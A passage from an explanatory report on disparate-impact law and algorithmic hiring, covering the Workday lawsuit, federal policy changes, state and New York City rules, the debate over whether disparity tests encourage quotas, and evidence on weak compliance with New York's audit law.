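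The third step gives employers mixed incentives. If an employer finds a less discriminatory algorithm and doesn't adopt it, the search becomes evidence against the employer. An employer that never searches avoids creating that evidence, and applicants rarely have the data to search for themselves. But a documented search that finds nothing better is good evidence for the defense. The safest course is to search before release, when the employer can still adopt what it finds.

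### Federal retreat, state laws and lawsuits

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rely on disparate impact as little as the law allows and to give cases based on it low priority (Executive Order 14281). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organizations that receive its funding. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion and the plan to rescind the hiring guidelines behind the four-fifths rule continued the same policy.

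An employer now faces less risk of a federal investigation, but applicants can still sue under Title VII, and courts do not have to follow the executive branch's reading of it. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The judge did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates, but the first ruling makes it harder for a vendor to argue that only its customers are responsible for bias.

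Some states and cities have their own rules.

| Place | Main rule for employers | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | An independent bias audit every year, with published impact ratios by sex and race | July 2023 |
| California | Existing discrimination law covers automated decisions, and employers keep the data for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | No AI that results in discrimination, and no use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group | January 2026 |

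Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers jobs, lending, housing and other areas, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025, another executive order criticized the Colorado law and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An assessor should check the current text of these rules before relying on them.

### Whether disparity tests do more harm than good

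Critics of disparate impact argue that it pushes employers toward quotas. An employer with unequal selection rates can't know in advance whether a court will accept its reasons, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even if the employer wins. The cheapest protection is to equalize the selection rates, which means judging some applicants by their group. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the 2009 New Haven firefighters case that the doctrine puts a "racial thumb on the scales." Critics also argue that the employer may not have caused the gap, for instance if local schools prepared one group worse than another.

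With language models, the corresponding worry is that developers will distort the output to correct bias. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. The executive order of December 2025 argued that Colorado's law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. The hiring tests in which language models favored Black and female candidates suggest that overcorrection may be a problem, although nobody has established that it caused those results.

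The best argument for disparity tests is the algorithm that predicted patients' health costs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage although its developers had no apparent intent to discriminate. A law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would have given nobody a reason to investigate. The remedy was to choose a better target for the algorithm to predict, which didn't require a quota.

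Defenders of the doctrine can also point out that the second step lets employers keep practices they can justify, and that Title VII includes a provision that employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. These points answer the charge that the law requires quotas, but they don't fully answer the charge that cautious employers adopt them anyway. It is hard to measure how often this happens because an employer that used an illegal quota would be unlikely to admit it.

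Much of this dispute is about what to do when a disparity is found, and it gives little reason not to measure disparities. Researchers compared groups to find that some models favored Black and female candidates, so detecting bias against White men takes the same tests as detecting bias against Black women. An organization can run these tests and then look for a better target, better data or an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, without using different cutoffs for different groups.

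### Whether mandatory audits change practice

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether compulsory audits work. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about hiring software.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that dislikes its audit results can conclude that the law does not cover its tool and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that uses no such software, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance."

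Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in about two years. Applicants often can't tell that software screened them, so few would know to complain.

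The city's rules set no pass mark for audits. They also let an audit combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so even a properly conducted audit can miss a disparity. This kind of pooling hid the disparities at pymetrics.

The evidence shows that this law produced few public audits, but it does not show that audits are useless, because neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. A stronger rule would define which tools it covers instead of letting employers decide, require results for each job, and have a regulator check a random sample of companies instead of waiting for complaints. It would also need to require employers to explain or reduce the disparities they find, because the present law lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.
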